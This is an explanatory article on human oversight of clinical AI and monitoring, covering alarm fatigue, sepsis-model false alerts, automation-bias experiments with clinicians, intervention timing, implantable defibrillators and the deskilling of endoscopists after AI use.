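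Evidence that alarm fatigue harms patients is much weaker. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026) surveyed 92 nurses and nursing technicians in São Paulo and found that 85% of the nurses and 69% of the technicians said frequent false alarms reduced their attention or response. Only 18% and 19%, respectively, had experienced an adverse event related to an alarm, and those events may not have involved fatigue.

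A nurse in the 2025 interviews described a colleague who had her back to a patient when his blood pressure fell. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so staff noticed late. They resuscitated the patient, but his recovery was "less than ideal".

Two older US counts appear throughout this literature. According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recorded 98 serious alarm-related events between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal, and the FDA counted 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010. *Alarm fatigue and sleep quality in medical staff* says that alarm mismanagement caused the 566 deaths. "Alarm-related" is the safer description, because the narrative review also covers incidents in which a battery failed or someone attached a lead wrongly, and if the alarm never sounded, listening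 more closely would not have helped. However, *Alarm fatigue and sleep quality* warns that the true number of deaths and injuries from alarm fatigue is probably higher than recorded, because they are hard to identify.

Decent evidence links heavy alarm loads to slow or absent responses, though much of it comes from nurses' self-reports. Some patients very likely die as a result, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often.

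### A sepsis model that alerted often and missed most cases

Alarms from a machine-learning model can overload staff in the same way. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common cause of death in hospital and begins with vague symptoms. In 2018 the health records company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

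Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the threshold the researchers studied, the model alerted on 6,971 stays, or 18%, yet missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Alerting on a random 18% of stays would have missed about 82%. Only 12% of the alerted patients had sepsis, and most of those were already receiving timely antibiotics. Only 183 were not, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

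A different threshold would not have fixed it. In the detection formula, these figures give a b√I of about 0.5, compared with 2.93 for the invented monitor. With so little separation between patients with and without sepsis, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the cases would also have flagged nearly 80% of the other patients.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the Michigan team's 0.63. The AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for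 example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

The model's inputs also included antibiotics. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score, then receive an alert that partly repeated her own suspicion and added little independent evidence. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

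Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It outperformed the original at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The threshold needed to do this ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong for another.

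As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

The balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on the alert threshold. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. At a low threshold, it caught 82% of sepsis cases but also flagged 19% of patients without sepsis, which amounts to about 4,800 true alarms and 37,000 false ones.

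Counting patients also understates how many alerts staff hear, because one patient can set off many. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area by patient and by prediction. Per patient, the second version gave six false alerts for every true one, with an AUROC of 0.86. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it gave 24 false alerts for every true one and the AUROC fell to 0.62. They tested the generic version at a single health system, and retraining would probably improve it. But Wong and Currey's team found that even retrained models gave 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

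### Watching for rare events

An overseer who gets few alarms has a different problem, because she must keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem in the 1940s, after radar operators had missed submarines. His volunteers watched for two hours as a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour than during it, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

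The detection formula allows two explanations. A tired watcher may take in less evidence, which lowers I, or may come to expect nothing and wait for stronger evidence before reporting, which raises a. Mackworth's result may not apply directly to a ward nurse, who walks about, talks to patients and changes tasks. It fits a technician in a remote monitoring centre much better.

More accurate machines are harder to monitor. Suppose a closed-loop pump recalculates a dose every minute and gets one decision in 10,000 wrong. A nurse overseeing the pump for one patient would encounter an error about once every 14 twelve-hour shifts, with nothing to correct in between.

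Assigning more patients to the person monitoring them means more events to catch but less time for each patient. In a hypothetical remote centre, one technician watches the heart tracings of 40 patients, looking at each for three seconds. She returns to the same patient every two minutes, so she has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing an abnormal rhythm that lasts 30 seconds. She has to rely on alarms for the rest, and each added patient brings more of them. At the Kenyan rate of nine audible alarms per patient per hour, 40 patients would produce six a minute.

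A bedside nurse reaches her limit much sooner because she has to walk to the patient. If each alarm took her two minutes, alarms from three babies at the Kenyan rate would take up 54 minutes of every hour, and she could not cover a fourth baby. The average rate also understates the workload at busy times. In the 2021 study of the alarm manual, 60% of alarms came during morning shifts, when doctors' rounds, procedures and visitors also take up nurses' time. In the São Paulo survey, 21% of nurses but only 3% of technicians said there were too few staff to respond to alarms.

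### Fewer alarms, and the events they may lose

Hospitals can mute repeated alerts. Wong and Currey's team recommend this for the sepsis model, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones were false. But in an analysis by Tuttle and Maas's team, the same eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, and that the mute then blocks the correct alert that would have followed.

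Clinics can instead use machine learning to try to remove only the alarms that don't matter. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) followed 445 patients with small heart monitors under the skin that send suspected abnormal rhythms to a clinic. After the clinics switched on an AI filter, the number of alerts that staff reviewed fell from 4,261 to 2,509, or 41%. The filter suppressed 1,007 of the 3,516 alerts that would otherwise have arrived, or 29%. The rest of the fall occurred because there were fewer alerts to filter in the second period. Neither percentage shows whether any of the suppressed alerts recorded a dangerous rhythm, and someone would have to review them to find out.

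*Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (2024), a review of continuous monitoring in hospitals, describes two studies that reduced the number of alarms per patient without detailing the effect on sensitivity. This weakness is common, and it leaves readers unable to tell whether the monitors also missed more real emergencies.

Warning tools can be compared fairly by counting their alarms at the same sensitivity. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) makes this comparison for DeepiCARS, an intensive care model, and reports fewer alarms per occupied bed per day than competing tools, at no lower sensitivity. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) found a 38% lower false-alarm rate in a simulation on stored patient data, while the system still caught 84.6% of events. The simulation did not include clinicians'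 responses, and neither result shows that more patients survive.

*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that clinical staff agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores every patient six times a day, for 120 scores a day. If 5% of scores trigger an alert and one alert in five is real, staff receive six alerts a day, about five of which need no action. If the unit will accept only two alerts a day, with at least one in three real, no more than 1.7% of scores can trigger an alert.

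At its 1% false-alarm setting, the hypothetical monitor almost exactly meets that budget. It raises 172 alerts in 10,000 periods, and 42% of them are real. It also misses 27 of the 100 deteriorations. A unit that chose this setting would know in advance to expect such misses, and would need scheduled bedside checks to find those patients.

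## Whether clinicians recognise wrong AI advice

A nurse who answers an alarm or reads a recommended dose still has to decide whether the software is right. She can go wrong by trusting it too much or too little.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) divides the mistakes caused by automation bias, or too much trust in AI, into errors of commission and errors of omission. A nurse makes an error of commission if a faulty sensor leads the program to recommend a higher dose and she approves it even though the patient is alert and warm. She makes an error of omission if she disregards the patient's fast breathing because the deterioration score stays low.

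The opposite mistake is to reject correct advice, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. An experiment that measures only one of these mistakes can make clinicians look much better or worse at judging AI advice than they are.

### An AI that failed in stages

The heart-sound experiment described earlier measured both. Schlicker and colleagues told their 48 participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy fell from 90% to zero over the four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

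There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every wrong answer there matched the AI's. Participants were right 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and followed the AI's wrong advice the other 42% of the time.

Participants rejected more than half of the last ten recommendations, but few realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) reported one when the researchers asked about changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. On a ward, a nurse who rejected bad advice without realising that the system was failing would correct some of her own cases but not report the fault, and her colleagues would keep getting the same bad advice.

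The participants also rejected correct advice. Following the AI throughout the first block would have given a score of 90%, but the participants averaged 81.5%. They must therefore have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. The hypothetical nurse in the first section wrongly overrode only 0.3%. At 10%, she would wrongly override 990 of her 9,900 correct recommendations to catch some of the 100 wrong ones. The 0.3% figure therefore looks optimistic, although a recommended dose may be easier to judge than an isolated heart sound.

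The first section compared these results with the AI alone and the person alone. The third standard is a tolerable level of residual risk. Schlicker and colleagues did not set one, but even the 19% error rate in the best block would be hard to defend if the classification were the final diagnosis.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Half of the participants had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's recommendation. They could then change their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make clinicians test the advice against a view they have already formed. The other half saw the recommendation first.

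Judging before seeing the AI's advice did not help participants. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first.

The participants' unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, and in the last three it was higher than their accuracy with the AI. After listening and forming a view, they too often replaced a right answer with a wrong one when the AI's answer differed from theirs.

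Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their initial judgements had fallen by the third block, while their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. Someone who believes an AI is 96% accurate may take each disagreement with it as evidence of their own mistake.

That can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is 96% accurate, she should usually defer to it, because it will be right in 89% of their disagreements. But if its accuracy has dropped to 60%, it will be right in only a third of them, and she should usually keep to her own judgment. She doesn't know whether its accuracy has dropped, so she can't tell which to do.

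The physician could estimate how accurate the AI is from how often she disagrees with it. She would disagree in 27% of cases with an AI that is 96% accurate, in 45% with one that is 60% accurate, and in 75% with one that is always wrong. She would struggle to see the difference between 27% and 45% in ten cases, but a hospital that recorded first judgements from hundreds of cases would see it easily. First judgements may therefore be more useful for tracking how often clinicians and the AI disagree than for preventing clinicians from abandoning a right answer because of the AI's advice.

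The 12.5-point gap between the two groups is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had 24 people, and the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 7 points for that gap. It is safer to conclude only that cognitive forcing did not help here.

The design has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The worst advice and the mismatched pictures appeared together, so nobody can separate their effects. The sounds came from an existing dataset rather than live sensors, and the researchers edited the AI's recommendations by hand to introduce errors. Participants could not examine a patient or check vital signs, so they had less evidence than a nurse at the bedside, though usually more time to think about it.

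### Wrong advice on scans and written cases

Older experiments with other materials found similar or larger effects. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI. They rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The supposed AI suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

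| Radiologists | Correct rating when the advice was right | Correct rating when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. All three groups also departed from correct advice about a fifth of the time, so participants in this experiment also made both kinds of mistake.

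According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these ratings with ratings made without AI advice. So the experiment shows that performance depended heavily on the advice, but not how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made without it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison for another kind of image. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked a false positive, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI and only 7 times out of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

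The study is small, with 30 ratings per group, but it suggests that experience can sometimes protect completely against a false mark. A false mark may be easier to refute than a wrong BI-RADS category because it points to one spot that an expert can inspect, while a category sums up a whole image.

Errors of omission can begin before the clinician makes any judgement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also settled on the cancers less often and for less time, so the false reassurance interfered with noticing as well as judging, two of the four steps set out earlier.

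Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested AI advice by asking 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to work out from written cases why patients had acute respiratory failure. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) gives their unaided accuracy as 73%. Each participant saw six cases with AI predictions, and in three of them the researchers had deliberately biased the AI. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

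The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the ordinary AI raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased AI lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, a hospital would lose the benefit if about one in five predictions were biased.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, compared physicians who received some erroneous recommendations from a language model with physicians who received error-free ones. Physicians could choose whether to use the model, which was ChatGPT-4o according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). The erroneous advice misled physicians despite their training in AI, according to Sánchez's review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Both groups had access to AI, so the trial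 does not show whether physicians would have done better without it.

The mammography experiment used a fictitious AI system, and the systems in the other experiments are now old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But the experiments measured how clinicians respond to wrong advice, and a better model does not make clinicians better at recognising its remaining errors. Schlicker and colleagues expect long use of a highly accurate system to increase trust, which may make clinicians worse at recognising them.

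None of these experiments used live sensor data. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, nobody has yet run a comparable experiment in which sonographers are deliberately given wrong suggestions during a live ultrasound scan. Researchers have an ethical reason not to give false advice to someone treating a real patient, so evidence from live care has to come from errors that occur naturally.

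Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe evidence from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where clinicians used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Clinicians often failed to stop this advice, and 67 of the recommendations (58%) ended up in the final notes. In another 118 encounters, an existing risk was fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the AI.

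### Mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway

A clinician who agrees with wrong AI advice might have made the same mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, so its count could include mistakes that the AI did not cause.

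*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The same AI produced diagnostic suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some.

Doctors gave the AI's wrong suggestion as their diagnosis 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% of the time when it was hidden. The AI's influence therefore accounts for only about 17 points, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Without the hidden condition, researchers might have attributed the whole 55.8% to automation bias.

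This suggests that doctors judge independently of the software, but that independence is not enough to make oversight protect patients. Doctors and software tend to find the same cases difficult and to make the same mistakes in them, so a doctor can approve a wrong diagnosis without being influenced by the software.

In the first section's arithmetic, the hypothetical nurse noticed and correctly judged 60% of the wrong recommendations. That is at the top of the range in these studies, although their tasks differed from hers. The heart-sound participants resisted 58% of the wrong advice in the last block, and the three groups of radiologists gave correct ratings in 20% to 46% of cases with wrong advice.

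### Correct advice that clinicians reject

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) examined AI advice that was mostly right. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and severe cases may need a new valve. Five US cardiologists each read 200 stored echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) with and without an AI's output. An expert panel had judged that 100 of the scans showed severe stenosis, and the AI flagged all 100.

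The cardiologists missed severe stenosis in 20.6% of their readings of those scans without the AI and in 16.2% with it. They would have missed none if they had always accepted the AI's flag, but their misses fell by only about a fifth, and the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Most of the misses were in patients with a low pressure difference across the valve, whose disease is harder to recognise. With the AI, the cardiologists took 4.5 minutes per scan instead of 6.0.

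They had some reason to be cautious. The AI also flagged 18 of the 50 scans that the panel had classed as moderate stenosis, so anyone who accepted every flag would have overdiagnosed those 18. Half of the scans showed severe disease, which is less common in ordinary practice, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong there. The AI's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the software applies guideline cut-offs that the researchers also used to define severe disease.

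The AI's maker sponsored the study and employed one of the researchers. The improvement in overall accuracy became significant when the researchers left out one cardiologist who had not benefited. They chose to do this after seeing the results, so this improvement is poor evidence that the AI helps. The main result, that cardiologists mostly kept to their own diagnoses, is more credible because it runs against the sponsor's interest.

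Less experienced cardiologists seemed more willing to take the AI's advice, although with five readers this could easily be chance. If the difference is real, it fits the mammography result. Experienced clinicians rely more on their own judgement, which protects patients from wrong AI advice but also makes them less likely to benefit from correct advice.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which physicians also gained little from a model that outperformed them. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected its correct answers, but they may also have failed to ask it the right questions, since they had to query the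 model rather than being shown its recommendations.

### When the person and the AI do better together

Some combinations of clinicians and AI work well. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the extra detections were not offset by more missed cancers.

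AI also helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer, when they examine the bowel with a camera (colonoscopy). In one trial with 685 patients, software that marked possible growths on the live video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

The colonoscopy trials come closest to an AI-IoT system, because the software interpreted a live signal while the doctor worked. Doctors can easily check whether a mark is false by looking directly at the tissue, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which doctors responded less to the software's prompts as a procedure went on.

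These trials show that clinicians can do better with AI than without it, but not how often clinicians corrected the AI when it was wrong. Neither the Swedish trial nor the colonoscopy trials included a group in which the AI worked alone. The Spanish simulation shows that an AI can help overall and still mislead. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without the AI could not consult any other reference, and the researchers' affiliations included the software's maker.

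Whether a combination gains or loses depends on three quantities. Let r be the share of cases in which the AI is right, c the clinician's accuracy in those cases, and w her accuracy in the rest:

accuracy together = r × c + (1 − r) × w

A clinician using an AI is more accurate than the AI alone only if she corrects more of its wrong answers than she spoils right ones. This means (1 − r) × w must exceed r × (1 − c), where r is how often the AI is right, c is how often she is right when the AI is right, and w is how often she is right when the AI is wrong. For the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, c was 0.823 and w was 0.455. At those rates, they would improve on any AI that was right less than 72% of the time and do worse than a more accurate one. For the inexperienced group, the threshold is 49%.

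The AI must also be accurate enough for the pair to outperform the clinician alone. Suppose one of those very experienced radiologists was right in 70% of cases unaided. The AI would help her only if it was right in more than 67% of cases, so the pair would outperform both the radiologist and the AI only if the AI's accuracy was between 67% and 72%. If she was right in 75% of cases unaided, the AI would have to be more than 80% accurate to help her. An AI that accurate would do better without her, so the pair could not outperform both.

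The range widens when the clinician can tell good advice from bad. Suppose she is 80% accurate on her own, and with the AI's advice she is right in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 70% of those where it is wrong. Together they would be more accurate than either alone for any AI between 40% and 93% accurate. This assumes that her rates stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, which is only roughly true, since people adjust somewhat to a less accurate one.

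Schlicker and colleagues saw losses on both sides of the range, and for both they cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). A 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, found possible benefits that varied with the task, and substantial uncertainty about most outcomes. A hospital therefore has to measure how its staff and an AI perform together, because it can't infer this from the accuracy of either alone.

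### Explanations, confidence displays and training

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians see that an AI has reached its answer for a bad reason. They gave half of their 457 participants a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI most. The ordinary AI improved accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. Heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased AI, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in a patient over 80. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap shows before they can use it.

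*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. There is fairly good evidence that heatmaps don't protect clinicians from bad advice. There is less evidence about other explanations, such as a list of the sensor readings behind a score with the time each was taken, which a nurse could check against the patient.

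A confidence display shows clinicians the AI's confidence in its output. Dratsch recommends showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a more elaborate version, which shows physicians the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

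This kind of signal can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a display marks 60 of a program's 100 errors as uncertain and shows the other 40 as confident. A nurse who catches 80% of the marked errors and 20% of the rest will catch 56, hardly more than the 54 that the nurse in the first section caught without any display. A broken sensor may well cause errors that the display shows as confident, because the model receives a false reading that looks clean and plausible.

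Stating the AI's general accuracy can also lead users to trust it too much. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure they gave participants made them trust the AI for too long. The figure came from an earlier validation and was never true of the system participants used. Hospitals face the same problem when a system performs worse locally than the vendor's figure suggests, as the first Epic sepsis model did. Displaying a figure from the hospital's own patients would be much safer, provided someone keeps it up to date.

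General training in AI did not stop erroneous advice from misleading the physicians in the 2025 trial. Dratsch also proposes teaching users how a system reaches its conclusions and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, but his experiment tested neither. Schlicker and colleagues want researchers to test training that gives clinicians a clearly specified oversight role. The team had asked its own participants only to classify heart sounds and had not told them that the AI might fail.

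## Time, skill and authority to intervene

A nurse who realizes that a machine is wrong can prevent harm only if she acts soon enough, knows how to do the machine's work herself, and has the authority to overrule it.

### Adding up the delays

An intervention succeeds only if it meets this condition:

alarm delay + arrival + diagnosis + action + time for the correction to take effect < time to harm

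Suppose a pump starts to deliver too much of a drug, and the patient will suffer serious harm in 10 minutes. A monitor sounds an alarm after 2 minutes. The nurse is with another patient and takes 4 minutes to arrive, 3 to work out what is wrong and 2 to reset the pump. She makes no mistake but finishes after 11 minutes, which is too late. If the excess drug then takes 3 minutes to wear off, the total is 14 minutes. If she had already been at the bedside, the total would still be 10 minutes, which leaves no margin.

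Alarm fatigue can make the response much slower. In the 2018 smartwatch study described earlier, nurses without the watch took a median of 8.1 minutes to respond to alarms that needed a response. At that speed, the nurse would have less than 2 minutes left for everything else, even if the alarm sounded at once.

Even when the average total is below the limit, many interventions can still be too late. Suppose a ward gets its average down to 9 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If the totals follow a normal distribution, about 37% of interventions will still take longer than 10 minutes. To be in time in 90% of cases, like the nurse in the first section, the ward would need an average of about 6 minutes with the same standard deviation.

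### Harm within days, minutes or seconds

A radiologist usually has days to check an AI's reading of a screening mammogram. She can look again or ask a colleague, so requiring her approval causes little delay. A brain scan for a suspected stroke is more urgent, because brain tissue may be dying while she reads it.

A ward patient with a developing infection may deteriorate over several hours, which gives the nurse time to repeat a measurement, call a doctor and see whether treatment helps. If the same patient starts bleeding heavily, the nurse may have only minutes to act.

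Staff also have only minutes to respond when a ventilator disconnects. A patient who cannot breathe unaided has just the oxygen left in her lungs and blood, and less of it if her lungs are damaged. A nurse can usually diagnose the problem easily and fix it quickly, by reattaching the tube or squeezing air in by hand from a bag. The outcome depends mostly on how soon the nurse hears the alarm and how far away she is. An intensive care nurse at the next bed is more likely to arrive in time than a nurse at the far end of a ward. Software cannot reattach the tube, so someone needs to stay close by.

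Some heart rhythms leave even less time. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart muscle quivers and pumps almost no blood. The person loses consciousness within seconds, and brain damage can begin within minutes, so someone at home alone is unlikely to get help in time.

### Shocks that nobody approves

People at high risk of such rhythms may have an implantable defibrillator, a small device under the skin with a wire that usually runs into the heart. This closed-loop device detects a dangerous rhythm, charges and delivers a shock, often in less than half a minute. The patient may be unconscious by then and unable to approve the shock. A remote technician would have to receive the recording, read it and reply while the patient's brain went without blood.

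Doctors therefore decide beforehand who should have the device, which heart rates it should treat and how long it should wait before giving a shock. Afterwards, they can review its stored recordings and change the settings.

However, the device sometimes shocks a patient who does not need it. It may mistake a fast but less dangerous rhythm, or electrical noise from a damaged wire, for a deadly rhythm. The patient is usually awake, and the shock is painful and may be followed by several more. Some patients become anxious or avoid exercise afterwards, and in rare cases the shock itself sets off a dangerous rhythm. A longer wait before each shock gives harmless rhythms time to stop by themselves, but it also delays the shocks that patients need.

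Requiring human approval would be a poor way to prevent unnecessary shocks. Suppose 20 of 100 patients need a shock and 10 others would receive an unnecessary one. A 3-minute approval step might prevent all 10 unnecessary shocks, but it would leave the 20 patients who need one without effective blood flow for 3 minutes.

Some patients temporarily wear a defibrillator that sounds an alarm before a shock, and a patient who is awake can hold down buttons to prevent it. Someone in ventricular fibrillation soon loses consciousness and cannot do this, so the device delivers the shock. This arrangement works because the device acts by default and the patient knows she is conscious, which its sensors do not detect. With most implanted defibrillators, people can intervene only later, for example when hospital staff hold a magnet over the device to suspend further shocks.

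In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, proposed a similar division for industrial plants. She argued that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Operators can shut a plant down manually if it can run safely for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures in between, they can gain time with responses they have practised until they can carry them out without thinking. Patients are harder to manage than most plants because nurses cannot shut them down and have to keep them stable, as pilots do with aircraft in flight.

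### The practice that automation removes

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation takes away the routine work that would have taught operators the skills they need to take over. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take control when something unusual happens.

Physical skill declines without use, especially the sense of when and how much to adjust a control. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator who used to make a few well-judged changes may overshoot and have to correct herself repeatedly, as an inexperienced operator does. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

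Knowledge declines too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who is not in control also has a poorer picture of the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture. Someone who must take over within a minute has to act without it. For the time condition, this means that operators who have lost practice take longer to diagnose and act, and a poor picture of the process makes diagnosis slower still.

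The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because staff take over less often. If a self-adjusting ventilator needed a nurse to take over once in every 1,000 shifts, a nurse who works 150 shifts a year would do so about once every seven years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Because simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

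She also worried that the first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors never would have. Similarly, a nurse who has adjusted ventilators for ten years can use that experience when monitoring an automated one, but a newly qualified nurse may not get the chance to gain it.

Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with earlier studies and examples from industry, but it does not measure how fast skill declines. The argument is convincing for tasks that people almost never perform. It is less clear how much skill they lose when they use automation for only part of their work.

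### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known medical evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using AI to find bowel polyps at the end of 2021. After that, whether a doctor had AI depended on the date of the colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

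The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found an adenoma or cancer in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

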